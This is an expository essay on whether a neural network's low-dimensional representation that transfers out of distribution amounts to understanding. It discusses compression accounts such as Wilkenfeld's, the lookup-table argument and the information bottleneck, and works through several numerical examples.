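# Does a lower-dimensional internal representation that generalises out of distribution amount to understanding?

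## What the claim says and what its terms mean

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the connections between the units until the outputs fit a set of examples. Trained networks now do many things that people would attribute to understanding if a person did them, and philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether the word "understanding" applies to networks too.

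One influential answer ties understanding to compression, which means describing data in fewer bits than listing them would take. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) traces the idea through information theory and AI research and quotes its best-known slogan, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's "comprehension is compression". Its main example is Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary records to three laws that also predict positions Brahe never observed.

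For a neural network, the claim has three parts. The network has a compact internal representation of whatever it deals with. It transfers, meaning that it still succeeds on data from a different source with little or no further training. And it transfers *because* the representation is compact. Much of the argument is over this third part. A network might have a compact representation but transfer for an unrelated reason, such as the new data being easy.

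An experiment at Imperial College London contains all three parts. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) took six systems of equations, each describing how three variables change over time, and converted the three variables into ten numbers by applying a random rotation and adding noise. They trained a network on three of the systems to predict the next ten numbers. Training left the network's 500 recurrent units fixed and changed only a narrow layer after them (the bottleneck) and a final layer that computed the prediction from the bottleneck's output. The network also predicted the systems it had not been trained on, but a version without the bottleneck fitted its training data and failed on new data. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that a network needs the bottleneck to generalise on this task. Defenders of the claim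 have this kind of result in mind, although removing the bottleneck also removes the only layer that learns gradually from its errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layer's narrowness.

### Three senses of "lower-dimensional"

For a given input, each unit in a layer has an activity, which is one number. A layer of ten units produces ten numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with ten axes, one per unit. That point is the input's internal representation. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) explains that neuroscientists picture brain recordings the same way. In practice, the researcher has a table with one row per input and one column per unit, as described in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025). A thousand inputs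 make a cloud of a thousand points, and most questions about dimension are about the shape of that cloud.

In the simplest sense, a representation is lower-dimensional if its layer has few units. A bottleneck layer meets this condition by design, whatever the network has learned. Jazayeri and Ostojic call the number of units the ambient dimension and point out that it does not reflect the structure of the activity.

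Effective dimension is the number of independent directions in which the points vary appreciably. To find it, researchers usually run a principal component analysis. This rotates the axes so that the first lies along the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, the next along the most spread-out direction at right angles to it, and so on. Each new axis has a variance, written λ. The participation ratio turns the list of variances into one figure, the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares:

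$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_n)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots + \lambda_n^2}$$

The participation ratio is close to D when D of the variances are about equal and the rest are negligible, which is the motivation *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) gives for it. It ranges from 1, when all the variation lies along one line, to the number of axes. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) describes signals between groups of neurons that nominally have ten dimensions but have an effective dimension near two. Suppose that two directions have a variance of 45 each and the other eight have 1.25 each. The square of the sum is 10,000 and the sum of the squares is 4,062.5, so the ratio is about 2.5. A cruder measure, the number of components that together account for 80 per cent of the variance, gives 2.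 Researchers also compute a participation ratio for a network's weights, and *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) reports both kinds, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes activity or weights.

Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables needed to specify a point on the shape. On curved shapes it differs from effective dimension. For example, points could be spread evenly round a flat circle of radius *r* in a ten-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the plane of the circle, where a point at angle θ has coordinates *r* cos θ and *r* sin θ. Each coordinate has variance *r*²/2, and the other eight directions have none. The effective dimension, measured by the participation ratio, is therefore (*r*²)² / [2 × (*r*²/2)²] = 2. The intrinsic dimension is 1, because the angle alone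 specifies a point.

| Points in a ten-dimensional space | Coordinates | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short arc of a flat circle | 10 | just above 1 | 1 |
| Whole flat circle, evenly spread | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Flat disc, evenly filled | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Ring wound through all ten directions | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The ring in the last row has the coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on up to sin 5θ. Its variance is the same in all ten directions, so its participation ratio is as high as the space allows, but one angle describes it completely. Similarly, Jazayeri and Ostojic report that the activity of the cells that track a mouse's head direction forms a ring with an intrinsic dimension of 1, twisted so that it spreads over many directions.

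Intrinsic dimension seems to be the better guide to how many things a representation encodes, but it is hard to estimate from noisy data, and most methods overestimate it. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) cautions that measures based on principal components fail on strongly curved shapes, but uses them because they agreed best with theory in the networks it studied.

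The sense of "low-dimensional" matters for the Imperial College network. *Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) describes its design as 500 units, a ten-unit bottleneck and three principal components. In the earlier experiment, Rajpal and Goodman found that predictions improved as they widened the bottleneck up to ten units, the width of the input, while the activity inside it stayed close to three-dimensional. So anyone who holds that this network transfers because it is low-dimensional has to mean its effective dimension rather than its number of units.

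### Description length and mutual information

Compression is not the same thing as having few dimensions. Its usual measure is description length. Let D be some data and M a model of them. L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(D|M) the number needed to state whatever the model leaves unexplained. On the definition that Queloz and Beckmann use, M compresses D if

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D)$$

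where L(D) is the cost of listing the data outright. An outcome to which the model assigns probability P costs −log₂ P bits, so expected outcomes are cheap and surprises are dear. A thousand coin tosses take 1,000 bits to list. If 900 of them came up heads, then under a model that gives heads a 90 per cent chance each head costs 0.15 bits and each tail 3.32. The total is about 469 bits, plus a few more to write down the model.

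Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is zero when the two are independent. Rajpal and Goodman assume bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, and for a single pair of variables with correlation ρ their formula gives −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, or about 1.2 bits for a correlation of 0.9. The assumption leaves out any nonlinear dependence. Network researchers often write that a layer "compresses" its input when the mutual information between the layer and its input is low. Such a layer discards information (all of it, if the output is the same for every input), but this need not produce a shorter description of the data.

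A representation with few dimensions can still need a long description. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, showed that a single real number can encode any dataset. The method writes the values one after another as the digits of one number, so 0.27, 0.81 and 0.40 become 0.278140. Multiplying by 100 and dropping the whole part leaves 0.8140, which begins with the second value, and repeating the step gives the third. Boué works in binary and then turns this procedure into a smooth formula with one adjustable parameter. But to encode fifty values at eight bits each, that parameter must be accurate to 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits, which is as many bits as listing the values directly. Past the fiftieth value, the formula's output has no connection with the data.

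A network could in principle do the same. *Autoencoders*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*, describes an imaginary network with a one-dimensional code that numbers each training example and uses the number to look the example up and reconstruct it. According to the chapter, this does not occur in practice. The example still shows that a one-dimensional code does not imply a short description. The reverse inference also fails, because the wound ring fills ten dimensions but takes only one line to write down.

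### Held-out and out-of-distribution data

Because a network can memorise its training examples, researchers test it on held-out data, which are new examples from the same source. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes this practice as a way to tell whether the machine has picked up real regularities. Success on held-out data rules out a pure lookup table but not a shortcut, a rule that rests on a correlation peculiar to that source, because the held-out examples contain the same correlation. Freeborn gives the example of image classifiers that rely on texture or background.

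Out-of-distribution data come from a source that differs from the training source in some stated way. The difference has to be stated because the labels can mislead. Rajpal and Goodman tested their network on fresh rotations of the three training systems and on three new systems. Training used random rotations throughout, so a fresh rotation comes from the same source and counts as held-out data. The new systems are out-of-distribution, although Rajpal and Goodman call them "held-out". Like the training systems, they consist of three variables hidden inside ten, so little changes except the equations. There is a separate dispute about how large a change has to be before success means much.

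### Kinds of understanding

Philosophers distinguish at least three senses of "understanding". Practical understanding is understanding how to do something. Freeborn's example is an athlete who reliably catches a ball and so has some grasp of how balls move, without any training in physics. Explanatory understanding is understanding why something is so, such as why a house burned down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports the philosopher Alison Hills's view that accepting a correct explanation on someone else's word is not enough for this, and that one must also be able to draw inferences from the connection between the explanation and what it explains. Objectual understanding is understanding a subject matter, such as quantum mechanics or the American Civil War, including its many parts and how they relate.

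Experiments on networks mostly bear on practical understanding, because they measure success at a task. Even that success can be narrow. Rajpal and Goodman's network predicts the next step of a system it has never met, but it cannot continue from its own predictions to generate the system's future course. The step from practical to objectual understanding is larger still for philosophers such as Linda Zagzebski, who connects understanding with the ability to articulate reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of chicken-sexers, who may know the sex of a chick without being able to cite any grounds. But it is much harder to accept that someone understands the Civil War and can explain nothing about it. Stephen Grimm disagrees with Zagzebski and holds that understanding, like knowledge, can be inarticulate.

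### Three readings of "amounts to"

The claim that such a representation amounts to understanding can be read in three ways. It can state an identity, on which understanding something is the same as having a compact representation that transfers because it is compact. It can state a sufficient condition, so that any system with such a representation understands, though other systems might understand without one. Or it can treat the representation as good but fallible evidence of understanding. A single case of understanding without a compact representation would refute the identity but not the sufficient condition. A system that has such a representation and still does not understand would refute both. Neither case would refute the reading about evidence, since good evidence can sometimes mislead.

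In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld equates understanding with compression, holding that having a small representation from which one can rebuild the rest is "what it means to understand". His account concerns persons, however, and it measures compression by description length. Applying it to a network with few effective dimensions requires showing separately that the network has a short description of its subject. Boué's number suggests that having few effective dimensions does not guarantee this.

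Queloz and Beckmann deny that compression is identical to understanding and call it the "representational shadow" of understanding. In their view, a system understands a domain if and only if it has a model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps to predict and compress data about it. A compact representation is therefore sufficient for understanding when its compactness comes from the domain's structure, and is otherwise ambiguous evidence. For example, a stenographer could compress Brahe's records by putting them into shorthand without learning anything about Venus. Freeborn treats compression as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, and also requires an internal model that tracks stable regularities in the target, is reliably connected to the target, and can be used by the system to derive its predictions.

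People who hold that understanding requires a grasp of meaning, articulable reasons or a mind deny that such a representation is the same thing as understanding, or sufficient for it. They can still disagree about whether out-of-distribution generalisation is evidence of understanding. A philosopher who requires reasons can count it as a partial sign, much as a teacher counts a good exam result. But someone who thinks a network would generalise equally well without grasping meaning has no reason to treat generalisation as a sign of that grasp.

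Some researchers object instead to the "because" in the claim, which they can do without taking a view on what understanding is. Rajpal and Goodman acknowledge earlier work in which networks generalised without compressing their inputs. The claim does not cover such networks, whether or not they understand anything.

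## The argument that compression is understanding

Philosophers who hold that compression is understanding think that the word "understanding" refers to the advantage that a student who works out a hundred answers from two rules has over one who memorises them. The student who uses the rules has less to remember and can also answer further questions.

### Unification, patterns and programs

The philosopher of science Michael Friedman proposed an early version of the idea in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974). *Explanation = Unification?* (2022) summarises his theory as follows: a law explains several others when it unifies them, so that scientists have fewer laws to accept independently. For example, anyone who accepts Newton's laws of motion and gravitation can derive good approximations to Kepler's laws for planets and Galileo's law for falling bodies, and need not accept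 those separately. Philip Kitcher criticised Friedman's theory and developed his own, which counts patterns of argument instead of laws. For Kitcher, people understand more when they can reach many conclusions by reusing a few patterns.

In *On the intelligibility of the universe*, Chaitin, who coined the slogan "comprehension is compression", treats a theory as a computer program that calculates observations. He defines the complexity of something as the size in bits of the smallest program that calculates it. In *The Halting Probability Omega*, he credits Leibniz with noticing that some theory always fits the facts, because a theory can be as complicated as the facts themselves. For Chaitin, a theory has value only if it is much smaller than its data.

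In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett used compression to decide which patterns are real. According to the website Geometry Matters, his criterion is that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is more efficient than listing every bit, even if nobody ever finds that description. In an example from Bedau and Humphreys's anthology, a program printed six images of black and white bars, each made of 900 dots, and added between 1 and 50 per cent noise. If the noise reverses each dot with a probability of 1 per cent, listing the exceptions to the bars takes about 73 bits. At 25 per cent it takes about 730, so describing the bars and their exceptions still takes fewer bits than listing every dot. At 50 per cent no description is more efficient than listing all 900 dots, so the pattern is no longer there. Dennett's criterion applies to the data, however, and leaves open what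 it takes for someone to understand them.

### Wilkenfeld's definition

Wilkenfeld acknowledges that he shares his central idea with Friedman and Kitcher, but he applies it to proofs, people, paintings and events as well as to laws. His leading example is a proof of De Morgan's laws, one of which states that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "not A or not B". In the formal system his students learn, the derivation takes 20 or 30 steps. Wilkenfeld can't recite them all, though a student who has just crammed for the exam may be able to. He remembers some basic facts, rules and rules of thumb, and rebuilds the proof from them when he needs it.

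Under his definition, one person understands an object better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she has a representation and a process that together generate more useful information about the object from an accurate, shorter description. She needs both the representation, which is what she has stored, and the process, which is her ability to unpack it. A logician who forgot the rules of the system would get stuck, and so would one who remembered the rules but forgot how to do a proof by induction.

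The length of the description separates understanding from memorising. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire soundness proof (a proof that a system of logic never leads from truths to a falsehood) to write faster in an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician stores far less and could work out the missing step. On this account, memorising something doesn't prevent someone from understanding it, since a person can know the multiplication table by heart and also have a short rule for producing it.

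The information also has to be useful in the context. Someone testing a logic student doesn't care which fonts the textbook uses, and a department expects more of the head of its logic programme than of a student who wants to pass a course. The person must also have some idea of which information is relevant. Otherwise, someone who produced many facts but couldn't pick out the important ones would count as understanding better than someone more focused. Wilkenfeld holds the accuracy condition most tentatively, and is willing to drop it if false theories, such as the phlogiston theory of combustion, turn out to provide genuine understanding.

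The definition is comparative, so it allows for very slight understanding. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter knows that he was late because a meeting ran long. This looks like a counterexample, because she seems to understand why he was late but has nothing compressed to unpack. Wilkenfeld replies that his spouse, who has sat through such meetings, can work out much more from the same fact and so understands his lateness better, which is all the definition requires.

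The compression account of understanding requires persons, but Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024) extend it to AI systems in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*. They point out that neural networks work better when their design makes them discard some information, for instance by respecting symmetries in the data. This is evidence that discarding the right information improves performance, but the dispute is over whether improved performance amounts to understanding.

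### Compression and adaptation as rival accounts

Wilkenfeld published the compression account in 2019. In *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), he held that understanding something means having a representation of it that one can manipulate in useful ways. On that earlier account, someone who understands the soundness proof could correct small mistakes in it and potentially prove soundness for other systems of logic.

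Wilkenfeld (2019) calls these abilities "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding. They are not sufficient because a person could repair the proof by following memorised instructions that are longer than the proof. They are not necessary because a meticulous logician might hold the proof in compressed form and never make a mistake with it, yet be unable to adapt it to any other logic. Wilkenfeld thinks this logician understands the proof.

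The claim about neural networks therefore combines two theories that Wilkenfeld presents as rivals. The compact representation comes from the 2019 account and the transfer from the 2013 account. The theories are closer than this rivalry suggests, because Wilkenfeld also writes in 2019 that real understanding requires being able to apply what one has "to a new array of cases". That requirement is compatible with the contrast between the accounts if the new cases are further facts about the same object, such as other theorems of the same logic, rather than different objects, such as other logics. In machine-learning terms, the 2019 account then requires something like success on held-out data, and only the 2013 account requires success on out-of-distribution data.

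A curve-fitting example in the 2019 paper supports this reading. Twenty-two data points lie near a quadratic curve, with some random error, and a tenth-degree curve fits them more closely. Wilkenfeld recommends the quadratic because a curve that reproduces the noise will predict new points badly. But he concedes in a footnote that the tenth-degree curve gives more understanding to anyone who wants to understand only those 22 points. So compression alone does not guarantee transfer, and defenders of the combined claim must argue separately that compression leads to transfer.

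### Description length for a table of sums

The argument can be made in terms of description length, as addition modulo 113 illustrates. This addition, which researchers have trained small networks to do, works like a clock with 113 hours numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which wraps around to 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, to write down, so the full table takes about 87,000 bits.

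A short program can replace the table. In the programming language Python, the line `[(a+b)%113 for a in range(113) for b in range(113)]` produces every answer in order. It has 51 characters, which take 408 bits at eight bits each. Between the full list and this rule are models that capture only part of the structure:

| Model, L(M) | Bits for the model | Answers still to list, L(D\|M) | Total bits |
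|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12,769 | about 87,000 |
| The order of the two numbers makes no difference | a few hundred | 6,441 | about 44,000 |
| Ordinary addition, without the clock | a few hundred | 6,328 | about 43,500 |
| Addition modulo 113 | 408 | 0 | 408 |

Someone who has noticed only that the order of the inputs makes no difference has found a real regularity and needs to memorise only about half the table. On Wilkenfeld's definition, she understands the table better than someone who has memorised all of it, but much less well than someone who knows the rule.

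Now suppose that a learner has seen only 3,831 of the answers, about 30 per cent. There are about 2^26,000 ways to fill in those places, but fewer than 2^409 programs of up to 408 bits. If the answers were arbitrary, the chance that any of these programs would fit them all would be less than 1 in 2^25,000. A learner who finds one that does has very good reason to think it reflects how the answers were produced, and so to expect it to work for the other 70 per cent.

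This is probably the best reason to think that compression leads to success on new data. But it assumes that the unseen answers come from the same source as the seen ones, so it supports claims about held-out data much more directly than claims about transfer.

### The lookup-table argument

The full table of sums would take up about 11 kilobytes, but a table of conversations would be too large to store anywhere. Defenders of the compression view can use this to argue from behaviour alone that a system has compressed something.

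The argument began as a reply to the philosopher Ned Block. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagined that programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies all make sense, and store the list in a machine. Each time a person types a line, the machine finds the conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. But Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. He concludes that behaviour alone cannot establish that a system thinks.

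Block knew that the list would be enormous. He cited an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposed that 10^15 of them make sense. A conversation of 100 sentences could then go in 10^1,500 ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible for his argument to work.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber asked how long such a machine could sustain a conversation if it had to obey the laws of physics. The number of possible conversations doubles with every extra bit of conversation, so a store of S bits covers conversations of only about log₂ S bits. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he put the storage capacity of the universe at 10^200 bits, a deliberate overestimate, which would cover conversations of about 664 bits. English carries about one bit per character, so a table that filled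 the universe would run out after about 130 to 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

Shieber (2014) refined the figure in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*. The universe-sized table could keep up a Turing test for about 37 seconds, or about 27 if the machine has to fetch its replies without exceeding the speed of light. A store with a radius of one mile and a terabit per cubic centimetre could do so for 5.6 seconds.

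A small table might still happen to contain the conversation a judge chooses, so Shieber has the judge draw conversations at random. A machine that can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations has about a 1 in 500 chance of replying sensibly in three-quarters of 100 random ones. With 1,000 conversations, the chance is about 1 in 10^27.

The same formula applies to language models. A model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each stores about 1.1 × 10^12 bits, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 40. A table of this size would cover conversations of about eight words. If a model of that size can talk sensibly for several minutes about whatever a judge brings up, it must be using something much more compact than a table.

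Some philosophers go further in their reply to John Searle, who argued that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. According to Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, they grant that this is true of a giant lookup table. But they think we can explain how a compact and efficient program could pass only if we suppose that it contains abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, finds the reply "extremely interesting" but declines to take a position on it.

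Shieber claims only that Block's objection to the Turing test fails, and allows that another might succeed. His caution seems right, because the size of the table rules out only exhaustive memorisation. Block himself described a machine that avoids this problem by calculating the movements of all the particles in a person's body to work out what the person would type. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so it need not grow with the length of the conversation, and Block thinks it arguably isn't intelligent either. He also mentions a more practical possibility, a mixture of stored conversations and simple tricks that does as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation.

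The argument also fails in small domains. A network that adds modulo 113 may have more than enough capacity to memorise the whole addition table, so its answers alone can't show whether it uses a rule.

### File compressors

Programs such as zip shrink text without understanding it, which suggests that compression isn't sufficient for understanding. The table of sums is an example. Each row is the previous one with its first number removed and one new number added at the end. A compressor that replaces repeated passages with pointers to earlier ones can therefore store the first row in full and, for each of the other 112, only a pointer and one number. If a pointer takes 21 bits, the total is about 3,900 bits, less than a twentieth of the original. The program does this only by matching repeated strings, and it can return only the entries it was given.

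Wilkenfeld agrees that not all compression improves understanding. If a proof happens to contain a run of similar symbols, remembering a rule for the run and learning the rest by rote would not help anyone understand it. He replies that his definition concerns people, and that it would be very surprising if a person could store a proof this way. When people do compress like computers, he thinks they often understand something. Someone who knows that the next patch of Picasso's *The Old Guitarist* is probably blue has grasped something important about the painting.

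This reply doesn't help anyone who wants to apply the definition to networks, since a network might well store a proof as patterns of symbols. A better reply for that purpose is that file compressors compress poorly. They typically need two to three bits per character of English, while a good predictor needs about one. Much of the difference presumably comes from regularities in grammar, subject matter and the world the text describes. Similarly, the 3,900 bits for the table of sums are nearly ten times what the rule needs. On this reply, understanding comes in degrees, as compression does, and zip has very little. Anyone who thinks zip has none must add another condition, as Freeborn does in treating compression as necessary but not sufficient.

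### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a single symbol for the whole table of sums modulo 113, the table's description would be one symbol long. In *The Halting Probability Omega*, Chaitin therefore calls a program "elegant" if no smaller program in the same language produces the same output.

The usual reply is that a programmer can run a program from one general-purpose language in another by putting a translator in front of it. The translator has a fixed length, so the shortest descriptions of the same data in the two languages can't differ by more than that length, however much data there is. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016) give a version of this result for probabilities, where the fixed difference in bits becomes a constant factor. Wilkenfeld holds that the choice of language matters little if the language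 is expressive enough and the data are rich enough.

Comparisons between descriptions of a small domain depend on the language unless the difference in length is very large. If a translator between languages takes 10,000 bits, changing the language can't make the full list of sums (87,000 bits) shorter than the rule (408 bits), but it might make the rule longer than the zipped list (3,900 bits).

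There is also no general way to prove that a description is the shortest possible. Chaitin argues in *Epistemology as Information Theory* that it takes an N-bit theory to prove that an N-bit program is elegant, meaning that no shorter program produces the same output. This is only a small problem for a definition of understanding that just compares one person with another.

For people, Wilkenfeld in effect uses human abilities to decide which language to measure compression in. Logicians can replace "and", "or" and "not" with a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". Critics of Friedman and Kitcher point out that the resulting system is more unified than the usual ones but much harder to understand. Wilkenfeld replies that most people could only memorise it, so for them it compresses nothing. That is plausible, but it makes understanding depend on the person's abilities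 as well as the number of bits. Anyone who applies the definition to a network has to say what replaces those human abilities.

### Human concepts and language models

If compression is understanding, it seems that a system that compresses more should understand more. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) report that language models compress concepts more than people do and lose distinctions that people keep. Their human data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and come from three psychology studies of the 1970s, in which people rated how typical items were of a category, such as how typical a robin or a bat is of birds. They then extracted each item's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside a model, from more than 40 open models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

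The researchers sorted each model's embeddings into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm, and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, embeddings from the models' input layers scored about 0.45 on average, and those from the best internal layers about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60.

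The models did much worse on typicality. If a model represents typicality as people do, its embedding of "bird" should be closer to that of "robin" than to that of "penguin". Shani and colleagues found that this closeness correlated with the human ratings at 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most text-generating models.

To compare compression, they used a score on which lower is better:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \times (\text{average squared distance from an item to the centre of its cluster})$$

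I(X;C) is the mutual information between items and clusters. If eight items are split into two clusters of four, it is 1 bit, because knowing an item's cluster narrows eight possibilities to four. The distance term penalises grouping items that the model represents as different, and its weight, β, was 1. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories for every number of clusters tried. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical efficiency, and that people's categories are less efficient because they support flexible reasoning. They also found no correlation between a model's score and its results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

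The result about compression is weaker than it sounds. K-means chooses clusters to make the squared distances small, and these distances are half of the score. People did not form their categories to fit a model's embeddings, so we should expect the human categories to score worse regardless of what the model had kept or lost. The clusters are also the researchers' summary of the embeddings, and a model may not use them to store or retrieve anything.

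The typicality result doesn't depend on k-means and is better evidence that the models lose something, although it tests only one way in which a model might represent typicality. It is compatible with Wilkenfeld's definition, which values a short description for the useful information it generates. A model that can't distinguish a typical bird from an unusual one therefore understands birds less well. Two-part description length has the same consequence, because any detail the model drops makes L(D|M) longer. The result does count against the cruder view that whatever stores the fewest bits understands the most.

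## Accounts that ask for compression and something more

Wilkenfeld's definition is about people, and anyone who applies it to networks has to explain why a program like zip, which compresses files, doesn't understand them. Since 2023, philosophers have written at least three accounts with neural networks in mind. All of them require compression, but they add different requirements to it and lead to different conclusions about what a compact network that generalises out of distribution has achieved.

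### Tamir and Shech's indicators

Tamir and Shech (2023) take three indicators of understanding from the philosophical literature and match each to something measurable in a network. Freeborn points out that a system may have one indicator and lack another.

| Indicator | In a person | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and robust performance | A child recognises new cats, and cats in cartoons | Low error on held-out data, and little further training needed for a related task |
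| Relevant information only | A cat's new collar doesn't confuse the child | A layer keeps information about the answer and discards the rest |
| Well-structured representation | A driver has a map instead of a list of routes | Different factors occupy different regions or directions |

Reliability is success on held-out data, and robustness is success at new but related tasks whose data come from a different distribution. For example, engineers often reuse the layers of a network trained to predict missing words for another task, such as identifying names in a text. The less further training the network needs, the more robust it is. The first indicator therefore covers transfer, while the other two concern the representation behind it.

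Tamir and Shech use two drivers to explain why a representation needs structure as well as relevance. One driver has memorised directions between every pair of places she visits in a city, and the other has learned a map. For 50 places, the first driver has to memorise 2,450 journeys, counting each direction separately, and many of them repeat the same stretches of road. Even if both drivers leave out irrelevant details such as scenery, the one with the map has less to remember. She can also find a way round a closed road, while the first driver's directions fail for every journey that uses it.

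The example is good support for the causal part of the claim about networks. The map is short because it shows each road only once, which is also why the driver can combine the roads into new routes.

### The information bottleneck

The second indicator has a mathematical form. Let x be a network's input, y the correct answer and h the activity of a hidden layer. H(y|h) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, that remains after observing h. The layer gets all its information from the input, so H(y|h) can't be lower than H(y|x). If the two are equal, the layer has kept all the input's information about the answer and is sufficient. A sufficient layer is also minimal if its mutual information with the input, I(x;h), is as low as it can be for a sufficient layer.

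The information bottleneck formula, which Tishby and Zaslavsky applied to deep learning in 2015, combines the two aims in one score, on which lower is better:

$$\mathcal{L} = H(y \mid h) + \beta \, I(x;h)$$

The number β sets how much weight minimality gets. The formula limits the amount of information, not the number of units, so it doesn't require a narrow layer despite its name.

Suppose a network receives one of eight equally likely photographs, four of cats and four of dogs, and has to classify it as a cat or a dog. The input carries 3 bits and the answer carries 1 bit.

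| What the layer keeps | H(y\|h) | I(x;h) | Score if β = 0.1 | Score if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which photograph it is | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Only which animal it is | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The layer that keeps only the animal scores best when β is 0.1, but a layer that discards everything scores best when β is 2. Minimality is therefore useful only while the layer stays sufficient or nearly sufficient.

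There is some evidence that reducing I(x;h) makes networks ignore irrelevant information. Achille and Soatto, whose work Tamir and Shech cite, partly covered the objects in images, which added information useless for naming the objects. When they gave minimality more weight, the hidden layers carried less information about the coverings, and test performance came close to its best. But I(x;h) is awkward to measure. In an ordinary network the input determines h exactly, so the mutual information is infinite or constant, and researchers have to add noise or group the values before they can estimate it.

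Tamir and Shech's third indicator is whether a network disentangles the factors in its input. In one illustration, red and blue points start wound together in a spiral, and the network's successive layers pull them apart until each colour has its own region. A small disturbance in the last layer then leaves a point in the correct region. Networks trained on pictures of chairs have learned separate directions for the chair's size, leg style and angle of view. Tamir and Shech report that giving minimality more weight generally makes networks disentangle more.

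But the formula can't detect a shortcut. Suppose the photographer found all four cats indoors and all four dogs outdoors. A layer that records only "indoors" or "outdoors" has the same score as one that records the animal. To tell the two apart, researchers have to test the network on different data, such as a photograph of a cat in a garden, so the second indicator needs the first.

### Evidence without a definition

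Tamir and Shech present the indicators as evidence of understanding and take no position on whether any of them is necessary or sufficient for it. They do not claim that any current system understands, and they leave open whether understanding requires a mind.

Tamir and Shech's example of a cat gate shows how the indicators can be used without a definition of understanding. The gate should open only for cats. Its controller could be a human, a heat sensor set to the warmth of a cat, or a neural network trained to recognise cats. They stipulate that the human understands the task. The sensor will probably let in a cat-sized dog, while the network might keep the gate shut. Researchers can also examine the network's layers to see which details it ignores and how it separates cats from dogs. The sensor has only a single on-off signal, so there is almost nothing to examine. On these grounds the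 network is closer than the sensor to the human's understanding, even if it doesn't understand.

This restraint makes the indicators acceptable to people who disagree about what understanding is. But the indicators can't settle whether a compact representation amounts to understanding, because Tamir and Shech don't say how much evidence would be enough.

### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn does propose conditions, for what the account calls "systematic understanding". They apply to one property of one target system at a time, such as the shape of Mars's orbit. A system understands the property insofar as:

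1. it contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target;
2. the model tracks the property without memorising it;
3. stable links, or "bridge principles", connect the terms of the model to the target;
4. the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

"Adequate" means good enough for the purpose, so a simplified or partly false model can qualify. Freeborn describes the conditions as deliberately minimal, and they do not require consciousness, language or knowledge of causes.

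The second condition makes compression necessary. When a system memorises, the length of its model grows with the number of examples. If Brahe had recorded twice as many positions of Mars, a table of them would have been twice as long, but Kepler's laws would have stayed the same length. A shortcut, like the one in the cat photographs, also compresses the training data, so compression isn't sufficient. Freeborn therefore requires the model to capture regularities that persist when irrelevant features change, which researchers can check by changing those features.

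Passing such a check doesn't prove that a system has compressed anything. A program could store every training photograph and give each new one the label of the most similar stored photograph. It would tolerate small changes in lighting without compressing the photographs. Freeborn says only that a robust system has "likely" achieved some compression, which seems right.

The third condition affects what counts as the system. A network trained on the positions of Mars produces two numbers, but nothing in the network makes them angles in the sky. Other software turns a date into an input and interprets the output as a longitude and a latitude. Freeborn counts this software as part of the system, so the system that understands is often the whole deployed pipeline rather than the trained network alone. He requires that these steps be fixed when the system is deployed, run automatically and contribute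 to its competence. These requirements prevent people from crediting a network with their own work, and they exclude a probe that a researcher trains afterwards.

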